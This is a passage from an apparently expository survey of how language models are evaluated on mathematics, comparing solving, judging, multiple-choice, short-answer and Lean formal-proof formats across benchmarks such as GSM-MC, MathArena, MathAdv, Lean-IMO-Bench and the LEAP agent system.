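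The other measure was how well a model predicts the text of mathematics papers, which some researchers treat as a sign of general ability. Lower prediction error is better, so scores on a good test should have a strongly negative correlation with it. The correlation was −0.822 for GSM8K and −0.915 for the grid. Squaring these figures shows that a straight line accounts for 68% and 84% of the variation, respectively.

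This is decent evidence that the grid's average was the better guide to those models, but it doesn't establish that the judging tasks are the reason. The grid also contains reworded and reversed problems, and GSM8K scores bunch together near the top, which weakens any linear relation. Comparing the grid's solving column alone with the full grid would settle the question. GSM1k consists of problems to solve, so agreement with it is weak evidence of mathematical ability beyond solving.

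Zhou and colleagues also found that the grid's average falls steadily as problems need more steps, while accuracy on the original problems fluctuates. Sample size could explain much of this difference. The 129 problems are spread evenly over seven levels, so each level has about 18 original problems but more than 400 grid items.

### Choosing from four answers

Picking an answer from a list is somewhere between solving and judging. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test called GSM-MC. They took the wrong options from incorrect answers given by 60 open-weight models. For the question about Natalia's clips, the options were 30040, 84, 72 and 96.

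Models that did better on GSM8K generally did better on GSM-MC too, with a correlation of about 0.86. The correlation fell to about 0.71 when the researchers used random numbers near the right answer as the wrong options. Real mistakes seem to make better distractors, though one of them, 30040, is implausible as an answer.

Scores on two formats can correlate highly and still differ in level. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got only 36.1% on GSM-MC, against roughly 75% on ordinary GSM8K in the experiments described earlier. The researchers had looked only at which letter the model gave the highest probability of coming next, which made testing about 30 times faster but meant the model couldn't write out any working. The test therefore both added options and removed the working, and losing the working did far more harm than the options did good. Some of the weakest models barely used the options. BLOOM-7B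 and Pythia-6.9B chose only B or C on 1,000 questions.

When a model can write out its working, options help in at least three ways. The first is guessing. If a model solves a share A of the problems and picks at random among k options on the rest,

expected score = A + (1 − A)/k

The second is working backwards. In the reversed ping-pong problem, suppose the options for x are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Trying 4 gives 4 + 5 = 9, which matches, so the solver doesn't need to set up an equation. The third is correction. A model that miscalculates and gets 4.1 will choose 4, the closest option.

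### The same 300 problems in three answer formats

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models the same 300 GSM8K problems as open-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The models could write out their working. The multiple-choice options were four numbers and "Something else". The third column below is calculated from the formula above, with five options.

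| Model | Open answer | Solving plus guessing | Right number listed | "Something else" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 58.7 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.0 | 58.4 | 10.7 | 5.3 |

Three models scored higher when the answer choices included the right number, but the gains were no larger than guessing would produce, to within half a point. One of the wrong choices was always within 5% of the right one, so picking the closest choice is risky. Llama-3.2-1B scored 37 points lower, so multiple choice can understate a weak model's ability as well as overstate it.

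The last column shows the strangest result. Song and colleagues had people check the working by hand and found that GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of the problems where "Something else" was the answer, but it chose that option on only 16.7% of them. The model usually got the mathematics right and then failed to conclude that its number wasn't listed.

The true-or-false results show a similar problem. Gemma-7B judged 98.3% of right answers correctly but only 10.0% of wrong ones, because it labelled nearly every answer "true". Testing it only on right answers would have made it look like an excellent judge.

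### Stronger models and the options

Models that reason at length seem to benefit more from answer options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, with and without options. They subtracted the expected score in the formula above from the actual multiple-choice score to find the gain beyond guessing. The model in the first section's example, which solves 60% of the problems and reaches 70% by guessing, would have a gain of 15 points if it scored 85%.

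Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning. These gains include correct guesses, but nearly every model kept an advantage after guesses were subtracted. Most of the 15 benchmarks are not mathematical, so these figures don't measure the effect on mathematics problems. Marking may also account for part of the difference, because a program can read a letter more reliably than an open answer.

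The researchers found that choosing the option nearest to a wrong result accounted for only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some models could beat chance without seeing the question, but mainly on benchmarks that were originally multiple choice. In converted benchmarks such as GSM-MC, the options revealed little about the answer. The gain from options in mathematics therefore more likely comes from using the question and the options together, as in working backwards. Multiple choice remained a good guide to open-answer performance when models finished reasoning before they saw the options.

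Harder wrong options didn't reliably remove the advantage, and hiding the options altogether can create other problems. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used MATH questions to examine a method in which the model never sees the choices side by side. It found that the method's verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the model could answer the question (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

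*Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (Huang and Liu, 2026) provides a cleaner test on mathematics alone. Huang and Liu took 198 problems on which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had run out of space before giving an answer. The model then had to give just the final value, with practically no room for working. Even when it saw a list of candidates, it had to write the value, so the list changed the information but not the kind of reply.

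| What the model saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The problem | 9.1% |
| The problem and its unfinished working | 33.8% |
| The problem and a list of candidates | 46.5% |
| All three | 59.6% |

When the unfinished working was shown, adding the candidate answers turned 56 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern on the same problems. The 37-point gain from the list alone is extreme because the researchers had selected problems that the small model hadn't finished. The list didn't raise the score on 200 other problems where the first attempt had ended with an answer, and the model got 192 right from its earlier working with or without it.

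*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared formats on calculation problems and found that models scored 12 to 27 points higher on multiple choice, after allowing for guessing and removing faulty answer keys. Models often calculated a badly wrong value and then chose the nearest option, sometimes while stating that their value wasn't listed. But without options, the models also had to answer with a working program, which may itself have lowered their scores.

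### MathArena: answers, false claims and formal proofs

By late 2026 the strongest models were too good at school problems for any of these tests to distinguish between them. MathArena, whose work on the AIME is described above, now draws its material from new research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues describe three benchmarks, each with a different task.

Each ArXivMath question has one definite final answer. The makers release a new edition nearly every month and retire each edition after three months. Since August 2026 they have favoured questions that were open until the source paper answered them, which was true of 25 of the 57 questions in that month's edition. The models can run calculations on a computer but have no internet access, so they can't look up the paper.

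In BrokenArXiv, the model has to try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. One concerns groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. According to this statement, there is a group with an odd number of elements in which two randomly chosen elements have exactly a 1/17 chance of giving the same result in either order. The model gets 3 points for pointing out that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that it has no proof or has changed the statement, 1 for proving something else without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved the original statement.

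ArXivLean requires a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. One problem is to prove that in 12 dimensions there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 equal balls so that they all touch a central one. The model gets the theorem in English and in Lean, and a program checks that the proof is valid and that the model hasn't altered the statement. A human reviewer keeps only theorems whose proofs seem feasible in Lean. Without this selection, models scored close to zero.

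These are the latest scores, from October 2026 for the first two benchmarks and September for ArXivLean:

| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv | ArXivLean | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 80.2 | 35.8 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0 | 39.8 | 39.6 | 62.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7 | 58.0 | 17.0 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3 | 49.7 | not tested | 40.5 |

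The ranking changes across the three tests. GPT-6.1 Sol comes first on ArXivMath (final answers) and BrokenArXiv (false statements) but third on ArXivLean (formal proofs), where Opus 5.5 leads. Gemini 4 Argon comes second on ArXivMath and ArXivLean but last on BrokenArXiv.

Some of these differences are small. The ArXivLean scores correspond to 25 proofs out of 53 theorems for Opus 5.5 and 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Under an exact McNemar test, that lead would be significant only if GPT-6.1 Sol proved no theorem that Opus 5.5 missed. There is much stronger evidence that Gemini 4 Argon is weak on false statements. It trailed Opus 5.5 on them by 23, 27 and 38 points in three successive editions, while the two models' ArXivMath scores stayed within 6 points of each other.

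The BrokenArXiv score measures both whether a model spots a false statement and whether it admits failing to prove it. A model that always said it had no proof would score 66.7%, more than Gemini 4 Argon or either of the open-weight models in the table. In August, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, recognised the statement as false in 77 of 168 responses and admitted in the other 91 that it had no proof, which gives a score of about 82%. If it had claimed a proof in those 91 responses instead, it would have scored 46%.

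The overall score averages over questions, so benchmarks with more questions count for more. ArXivLean supplies only 53 of the 373 questions in current use, or 14%. If the three benchmarks counted equally, GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over Opus 5.5 would shrink from about 5 points to between 1 and 2. Dekoninck and colleagues say the single score doesn't replace the detailed results.

### Is judging the same ability as solving?

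The main objection to drawing strong conclusions from these results is that solving and judging may be different abilities. A pupil can be good at word problems and bad at marking other people's work without their exam result being inflated. On this view, Claude 3 Haiku really could solve about 80% of those school problems, and its poor verdicts show a separate weakness in judging.

The results for DeepSeek-Math fit this view quite well. Training raised its solving score from 49.8% for the base model to 79.5% for the final version, while its scores on the other three tasks barely moved or fell slightly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on solutions alone is the wrong way to improve mathematical reasoning. But the model may have learned a real, narrow skill. Its poor judging is not evidence that its GSM8K score was inflated. That evidence comes from GSM1k, which tests the same task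 with new problems.

The abilities can't be entirely separate, though. Across the 26 models, the correlation between the solving score and the average of the other three is about 0.79. This is weak evidence for a single mathematical ability, because better models tend to be better at most things. But a model can also judge a final answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. A model that solves 80% of the problems would accept about 80% of the right solutions this way and reject nearly all the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 90%. Claude 3 Haiku got 44.3%. It could do most of the mathematics needed but evidently didn't use that ability, perhaps because it accepted the written solutions without checking them or because the prompt didn't lead it to solve the problems first.

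That argument doesn't apply to every kind of judging. Finding the first faulty step requires following someone else's method, and the right verdict can depend on convention. In *MAMath-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted five kinds of flaw into worked solutions, including redundant and repeated steps. They report that current systems remain vulnerable to such flaws, especially subtle changes to a solution's structure. But a redundant step doesn't make a solution wrong, so a system that accepts one hasn't necessarily misunderstood the mathematics.

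But people rarely make only the narrow claim. They say that a model is good at mathematics, and they use it to tutor pupils or check proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues call checking AI-written proofs one of the main bottlenecks in using models for research. If the claim covers both solving and judging, a solving score alone is a biased measure of the ability claimed. Claude 3 Haiku's solving score was 22 points above its average over the four tasks, though that figure is rough because the tasks use different scales.

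Both sides can be right because they are making different claims. The grid results are consistent with the claim that Claude 3 Haiku solves about 80% of these problems, but not with the claim that it understands school mathematics. Similarly, Gemini 4 Argon's 83.0% on ArXivMath fairly measures how often it finds the answer, but a mathematician who relied on that figure would trust its proofs too much.

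MathArena's three benchmarks use different questions, so GPT-6.1 Sol's drop from 90.4% to 35.8% doesn't isolate the effect of format. Some of the drop may be due to harder theorems. To separate the effect of the task from that of the mathematics, a test must pose the same theorem in each format, as MathAdv does with its multiple-choice questions.

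## One theorem as a choice, a short answer and a formal proof: MathAdv

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) contains 321 university-level problems from 13 fields of mathematics, 298 of which are also stated in Lean. Suitable problems have up to three companion tasks: a question with a short answer, a multiple-choice question about which theorem to use, and a reformulated version. GPT-5.4 scored 82.88% on the multiple-choice questions and 64.2% on the short answers, but only 10.62% on the Lean proofs. These scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks cover different sets of problems, but a large gap remains on the problems they share. However, other tests show that such gaps can shrink a great deal when a system can check and repair its Lean code.

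### A random walk as three tasks

In one problem, a counter starts at 0. At each step it goes up by 1 with probability p and otherwise down by 1, and it stops when it reaches a negative whole number a or a positive whole number b. The task is to prove that, if p isn't 1/2,

average number of steps = [a(1 − rᵇ) + b(rᵃ − 1)] / [(rᵃ − rᵇ)(2p − 1)], where r = (1 − p)/p

In the short-answer version, the model must give this formula, which the question doesn't state. In the multiple-choice version, it must pick the most useful result here from a list of five. The right choice is the optional stopping theorem. Roughly, this theorem means that if a quantity has no tendency to rise or fall from step to step, its average when the process stops equals its starting value.

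If p = 2/3, a = −1 and b = 2, then r = 1/2. On average, r to the power of the counter's position neither rises nor falls. It starts at 1 and ends at 1/4 if the counter reaches 2 first, or at 2 if the counter reaches −1 first. If q is the chance of reaching 2 first, then q/4 + 2(1 − q) = 1, so q = 4/7. The average final position is 2 × 4/7 − 1 × 3/7 = 5/7. The counter rises by 1/3 per step on average, so it takes an average of (5/7) ÷ (1/3) = 15/7 steps, or about 2.1. The formula also gives 15/7.

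Someone can pick the right theorem from the list without knowing which quantity to apply it to, and can give the right formula without showing that the theorem applies, although its conditions can fail. A Lean proof has to do both and establish facts that a textbook might cover in a line, such as that the average number of steps is finite. But only the proof version states the formula in advance. Because the tasks differ in these ways, format alone doesn't explain the differences between their scores.

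### GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover

These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Model | Choice of theorem | Short answer | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.88 | 64.2 | 10.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.00 | 66.7 | 5.31 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base model | 53.08 | 25.9 | 1.25 |
| The same after training on proofs | 32.53 | 32.1 | 9.06 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 21.23 | 4.9 | 10.62 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 19.52 | 4.9 | 11.25 |

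Goedel-Prover is an open-weight model trained to write Lean proofs. The SFT version proved as many statements as GPT-5.4 (34), but gave only 4 correct short answers out of 81. Its multiple-choice score is about what random guessing among five options would produce. The two models would tie on a benchmark with only Lean proofs, but their scores would differ widely on either of the other tasks.

Goedel-Prover can use some mathematics in proofs, so we can't conclude that it knows hardly any. Its training may have made it worse at following ordinary instructions. In the short-answer task, a reply without a boxed final answer counted as wrong, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how many replies lacked one.

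The DeepSeek-Prover results point the same way. Training on proofs raised the model's Lean score and its short-answer score but lowered its multiple-choice score by 20 points. It seems unlikely that the model got better at using theorems while forgetting which ones were relevant. (Smaller differences may mean little. A later version of this model scored 33.90% on multiple choice in one row of the results and 38.70% in another, where the only stated difference is a search method for Lean proofs.)

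GPT-5.4's results by field also show how loosely performance on the different tasks is related. In geometry it chose the right theorem every time but proved only 1 of 24 Lean statements. In linear algebra it chose correctly 70% of the time and proved 7 of 20. One likely reason is that Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proved results that Lean users build on, covers some fields much better than others. Gaps in Mathlib are also why 23 of the 321 problems have no Lean statement yet.

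### Which problems the percentages cover

MathAdv has 293 multiple-choice questions, although the published scores are consistent with a total of 292. Only 81 problems have a short-answer version, and half of those are in calculus or probability. The Lean scores are out of 320, more than the 298 statements that Yuan and colleagues describe. The extra ones are probably reformulated problems, because the results include 54 probability problems, which equals the 38 originals plus 16 reformulations in that field.

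The number of attempts differs too. Models had up to five tries at each short answer, while GPT-5.4 had 32 tries at each Lean proof, and one success was enough. More tries should raise a score, so this difference can't explain why the Lean score is so low.

The paper doesn't report how many problems GPT-5.4 solved in both formats, but its figures for each field set an upper limit. The model proved only two calculus statements in Lean, so it can have proved at most 2 of the 25 calculus problems that have short answers. Adding up these limits for all the fields gives at most 20 of the 81 problems with short answers. The model answered 52 of the 81 correctly, so it must have answered at least 32 without also proving them in Lean. Up to about 12 of these, mostly in topology, may have had no Lean statement, but that still leaves about 20, so the gap isn't just a result of comparing different problems.

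### Hints about which theorem to use

If a model fails to prove a theorem because it can't find the right approach, naming the approach should help. Yuan and colleagues tested this by turning the multiple-choice questions and their correct answers into hints for the Lean task. For the random walk, the hint would point to the optional stopping theorem.

Two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, proved more theorems with the hints, but the two Goedel-Prover models proved substantially fewer. The researchers suggest that hints in ordinary language interfere with the patterns these specialised models learned from formal proofs.

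DeepSeek-V3.2 improved even though it had already chosen the right theorem for 75% of the questions without help. Recognising a theorem in a list is easier than thinking of it while writing a proof, so a multiple-choice score can overstate how much of its knowledge a model will use.

A simpler possible explanation for Goedel-Prover's decline is that any unusual text in the prompt would have hurt it, whatever the text said. Adding an equally long sentence with no mathematical content would test this. The researchers didn't give hints to GPT-5.4, the model with the highest multiple-choice score.

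### Thirty reformulated problems

One of the original problems is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, are exactly the points (x, y) with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/2 + y ≤ 1. These points form a triangle. The weights for (x, y) are 1 − x/2 − y, x/2 and y, so the point (1, 1/4), for example, has weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

The reformulated task is to prove that the same triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) The two statements are equivalent, but proving the new one also requires the fact that a convex set containing the three points must contain all their weighted averages. Mathlib may make that step easy or awkward, so either version could be harder for a model for reasons unrelated to familiar wording.

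Yuan and colleagues conclude that their results show a consistent lack of robustness, but they reformulated only 30 problems, 16 of them in probability. These are the numbers of problems that models solved in only one of the two forms, with p-values from the exact version of McNemar's test:

| Models | Only the original | Only the new form | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
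| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Six models with identical counts | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

Only the result for Goedel-Prover-V2 is significant at the 5% level, and with 14 models tested, one such result could easily be due to chance. The most common result, 4 against 2, would often occur in six coin tosses.

The direction is more consistent, since 11 of the 14 models solved more problems only in the original form than only in the new one, and the other three had equal counts. But these 11 results aren't independent evidence. Six models with the same counts may well have succeeded and failed on the same six problems, in which case two or three awkward reformulations could produce the whole pattern.

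A much larger test supports the general claim. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, started from miniF2F, a set of 488 competition-level problems stated in Lean. They made 5 to 15 rewritten versions of each problem, for example by reordering terms or rearranging an equation. They used Lean to certify that each version was equivalent to its original, and removed any that changed the mathematical content. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of three provers solved within eight attempts, on the original statement and on a randomly chosen rewriting.

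| Model | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 → 51.6 | 51.7 → 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 → 53.9 | 52.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4 → 71.1 | 61.7 → 59.7 |

All three provers lost more accuracy on the validation problems, which developers often use to choose between versions of a model. Familiarity with the original statements is a plausible reason.

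On some problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original statement but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewritten version. Dividing 64 attempts among eight rewritten versions solved 68.8% of the test problems, compared with 66.8% when all 64 went to the original. Testing with a single formal statement can therefore underestimate what a prover can do on a particular problem, even though it overestimates average performance. These three models don't reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to stronger systems.

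### Proofs on paper and proofs in Lean

Unlike a short answer, a Lean proof requires both an argument and a formal language. A written proof also requires an argument, so comparing it with a Lean proof of the same theorem removes the first difference. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 200 theorems from mathematical analysis, half at undergraduate level and half from doctoral qualifying exams. The table shows how many theorems out of 100 each of three models proved in words in one attempt and in Lean within 32 attempts.

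| Model | Undergraduate, written | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, written | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 marked the written proofs, and it may have been too generous. But it would have to be wrong about almost all of them to explain the difference. (GPT-5.5's own Lean scores were 16% and 5%, with eight attempts per theorem.)

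Models that write better proofs in words don't always do better in Lean. GLM-5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 on proofs in words but lower in Lean. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model whose training included many Lean proofs, proved four of the undergraduate theorems in Lean, while GLM-5.1 proved one.

The most common failures were unfinished proofs and references to Mathlib results that don't exist or that the model misnamed. Others came from distinctions that rarely matter on paper. For example, Mathlib has one type of number for real values and another for the sizes of sets, which can be infinite, and Lean rejects code that mixes them up.

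Some failed Lean proofs also contain errors in the mathematical argument. One MathAdv problem concerns an element x of a cyclic group of order 15. Exactly two of x³, x⁵ and x⁹ are equal, and the task is to prove that x¹³ has order 3. GPT-5.4 correctly planned to show that x³ = 1 and therefore x¹³ = x. But in the case x³ = x⁵, it derived x² = 1 and then used this as if it were x³ = 1. A correct proof rules this case out, because in a group of order 15, x² = 1 implies x = 1, which would make all three powers equal. The attempt also contained Lean errors, but counting it only as a formalisation failure would hide the gap in the argument.

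### Olympiad problems in Lean-IMO-Bench

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with olympiad problems, which need little advanced theory and so depend less on what Mathlib contains. Lean experts created Lean-IMO-Bench by hand-translating 60 problems from an existing set of written-proof problems. The problems are split evenly into Basic and Advanced sets.

| Task | Model | Basic | Advanced |
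|---|---|---|---|
| Written proof, one attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Lean proof, 128 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Lean translation of a correct written proof, 128 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |

The first two rows come from different models, and the older one wrote the proofs in words. The scoring also differs. Lean never gives partial credit, but the human graders must have, because 55.2% of 30 problems isn't a whole number. Kung and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning isn't the bottleneck, because the model can already solve these problems in natural language. The table doesn't show this for the Advanced set, where the written score is only 17.6%. Stronger systems had done better by then. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), experts gave a version of Gemini Deep Think 89.0% on the Basic set and 65.7% on the Advanced set.

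The last row is better evidence. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given a correct written proof and only had to translate it into Lean, it solved no more problems than it had without the proof. Its success rate per attempt stayed at 4.6% on the Basic set and rose only from 0.2% to 0.8% on the Advanced set. For this model, working in one go, most of the difficulty was in writing the Lean code.

Translation also depends on how the written proof is phrased. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested several paraphrases of the same theorems and proofs and found that no style was best for every model. On miniF2F, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of fully correct translations ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's rate rose from 1.2% on the original wording to 12.7% on one paraphrase, while another model's fell from 21.3% to 17.6%.

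The gap between written and formal proofs also narrows on easier problems, where shorter proofs leave less room for error. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 miniF2F problems. It proved 86% of them with up to 32 separate attempts at each and no feedback.

### Feedback from the proof checker

People who write Lean proofs run the checker, read the error messages and try again. Yuan and colleagues let two models do this for up to three rounds without increasing the total number of attempts. GPT-5.4's score rose from 9.06% to 13.75%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.00% to 7.50%. Feedback worked well for fixing small coding errors, but many of the corrected proofs then failed because a step was missing or the approach was wrong.

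Results from other models are mixed. Klingner and colleagues compared 32 separate attempts with up to 32 rounds of revision for 14 models. On miniF2F, revision scored an average of 7.7 percentage points higher. On miniCTX, where each theorem comes with its own new definitions, revision scored an average of 1.4 points lower, but Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points from it and Gemini 3 Flash lost 24. Each set had only 50 problems, so a difference of 4 points is two problems, but the largest changes are hard to attribute to chance. The researchers suspect that smaller models lose track of earlier errors as messages accumulate.

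The two studies got different results for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. Klingner and colleagues found that revision raised its score by 16 points on miniF2F, while Kung and colleagues found that it solved fewer Lean-IMO-Bench problems with revision than with 128 separate attempts. The first result is doubtful because the model's separate attempts were nearly identical, perhaps because of a faulty setting. The model effectively had one attempt instead of 32, which made revision look better.

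MathAdv also tested agents, which are programs that let a model repeatedly use tools and choose its next step, so it can search Mathlib and test pieces of code. GPT-5.4 working through the coding agent Codex proved 14.1% of the statements in a single attempt. It found 21 proofs that the model had missed without the agent, but apparently missed about ten that the model had found in its 32 attempts. A second agent, OpenGauss, proved 8.1%. Most of the agents' proofs were short, and the researchers conclude that agents struggle when a theorem needs a new argument with many steps. But Codex had at most ten minutes per problem and OpenGauss five, so neither had much time to develop such an argument.

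### LEAP: dividing a theorem into lemmas

LEAP, the agent system that Kung and colleagues tested on Lean-IMO-Bench, gives the model far more time and a way to organise long proofs. It uses general-purpose models with no special training in Lean, and works as follows:

1. The model writes a proof in ordinary language, translates it into Lean, and revises the code using the checker's error messages.
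2. If this fails, the model proposes several smaller results, called lemmas, and writes a Lean proof of the theorem that takes them for granted.
3. Lean checks that the theorem really follows from the lemmas, and a language model judges whether they are easier to prove than the theorem.
4. The system then treats each lemma as a new theorem. It stores every lemma it proves, so that other parts of the proof can use it.

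The judgement in step 3 matters because a lemma can be useless even if the logic is correct. On one Putnam problem, a version of the system without this step proposed a lemma identical to a statement it was already trying to prove, and looped until it ran out of attempts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% of the Basic set and 3.3% of the Advanced set on its own. LEAP, using the same model, solved 83.3% and 56.7%, or 42 of the 60 problems. Twelve of the 18 failures were in geometry, which is known to be awkward to express in Lean, and the other six were in combinatorics.

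Partial versions of the system show where the improvement came from. On the Basic set, one attempt with up to 20 revisions solved 36.6% of the problems, compared with 20.0% for 128 separate attempts. Also dividing the proof into lemmas raised this to 73.3%, and sharing lemmas between different parts of the proof raised it to 83.3%. Every version used the same model, so the original 20.0% mainly reflected the method the model had to use.

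LEAP also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved none in 128 attempts. The 12 proofs took 822 minutes, a little over an hour each. Two other agent systems had also solved all 12. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence had reported on its *Aleph prover* page Lean proofs for all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems. The average proof took about six hours and cost $74, and the most expensive cost $1,469.

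*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) described the gap between formal and written proofs as massive, but reported that its system had narrowed it. Some newer benchmarks give models the tools to narrow this gap. ProofBench, part of Epoch AI's benchmark collection, lets a model search Mathlib and run code over up to 40 turns per problem.

Kung and colleagues also used LEAP on research-level mathematics. Given only the formal statements and definitions, it produced Lean proofs for nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another AI system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved all nine. LEAP also worked on a problem from the computer scientist Donald Knuth about dividing a network's links into three closed routes that each visit every point. For one key part of the solution, it turned about 20 pages of written argument into more than 5,000 lines of Lean. GPT-5.4's 10.62% on MathAdv came from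 separate attempts of at most 8,192 tokens each, with no feedback and no way to search Mathlib, so it is a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can prove in Lean.

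## How the suites differ and what a sound multi-format test needs

The seven suites differ in which parts of a problem they change, how they check their variants, and what they count as success.

| Suite | What varies | What stays fixed | Check on the variants | Score | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Names and numbers | Story and steps | People read ten variants per template | Mean accuracy over 50 sets | GPT-4o, o1-preview |
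| MathRobust-LV | Story, wording, letter for the unknown | Numbers and answer | Researchers corrected versions written by language models | Accuracy on originals and variants | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| VAR-MATH | Constants | Structure of the problem | Researchers derived a formula for each answer | Mean, and all variants correct | o4-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| GeoRepEval | Geometric notation | Figure and answer | Experts checked versions written by a language model | Accuracy per notation, and all three correct | GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS 20B |
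| Robust Reasoning Benchmark | Order and layout of the text, and some of its words | Values, logic and answer | A program restores the original | Mean accuracy over 8 or 16 runs | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| MathCheck | Task, and version of the problem | Underlying school problem | Three graduate students | Accuracy or macro-F1, averaged | GPT-4o, o1-preview |
| MathAdv | Task, plus 30 reformulations | Underlying theorem | Two experts, and the Lean compiler | Accuracy per task | GPT-5.4 |

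### Where the suites agree and clash

Strong models usually lose little accuracy when a problem's presentation changes but the mathematics stays the same. GPT-5 lost less than a point on the rewordings in MathRobust-LV, and GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on rearranged text. Larger falls tend to come with harder mathematics or a different task, such as writing a Lean proof. The suites also show that a model's average can stay steady while its results on individual problems change a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 94 geometry problems in Euclidean form and failed a third of them in at least one other notation.

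GeoRepEval doesn't fit this pattern well. GPT-5.2 lost about 13% of its accuracy when textbook problems that should be easy for it were put in vector form instead of Euclidean form. The extra work in vector solutions may explain part of the loss, but the low scores in every notation suggest that something else also went wrong.

The designers also disagree about what a test should change. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, object to new numbers because a failure could then come from either the logic or the arithmetic. They also object to variants written by language models, which may contain mistakes. Among the other six suites, only MathAdv's 30 hand-made reformulations avoid both objections. But the method in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* makes the model decode the text before it can start on the mathematics, so a failure could come from the decoding.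 Every way of changing a problem has side effects, and the best choice depends on what the score is supposed to show.

### Choosing formats to fit the claim

A claim about ordinary use needs formats that ordinary users would write. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to define a set of such formats with a small grammar for prompt layouts. One layout might put "Passage:" before the text and "Answer:" before the reply, while others might change the separators, spacing, capitalization or list numbering. The grammar excludes combinations that people would be unlikely to use. The researchers drew layouts at random from this set, so their results are evidence about the whole set.

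To support a claim about reliability under attack, a test should instead search deliberately for the most damaging format. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes expert edits that keep the answer the same but exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. One such edit lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on a single problem from 70% to 20%. This shows that a damaging edit exists for that problem, but gives very little information about how often a user would encounter one by chance. The same collection contains rewordings, renamed variables, typos, irrelevant details and versions with no solution. An average over all of these would be hard to interpret because the versions with no solution have a different right answer from the original.

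The choice of problems can bias a result as much as the choice of formats. Yuan and colleagues picked problems for MathAdv partly to expose failures, and contributors tried candidates on models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to see how well they did this. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting scores probably understate how well these models do on typical university problems, and they may be unfair to the models that the contributors tried.

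### Equivalent problems can differ in difficulty

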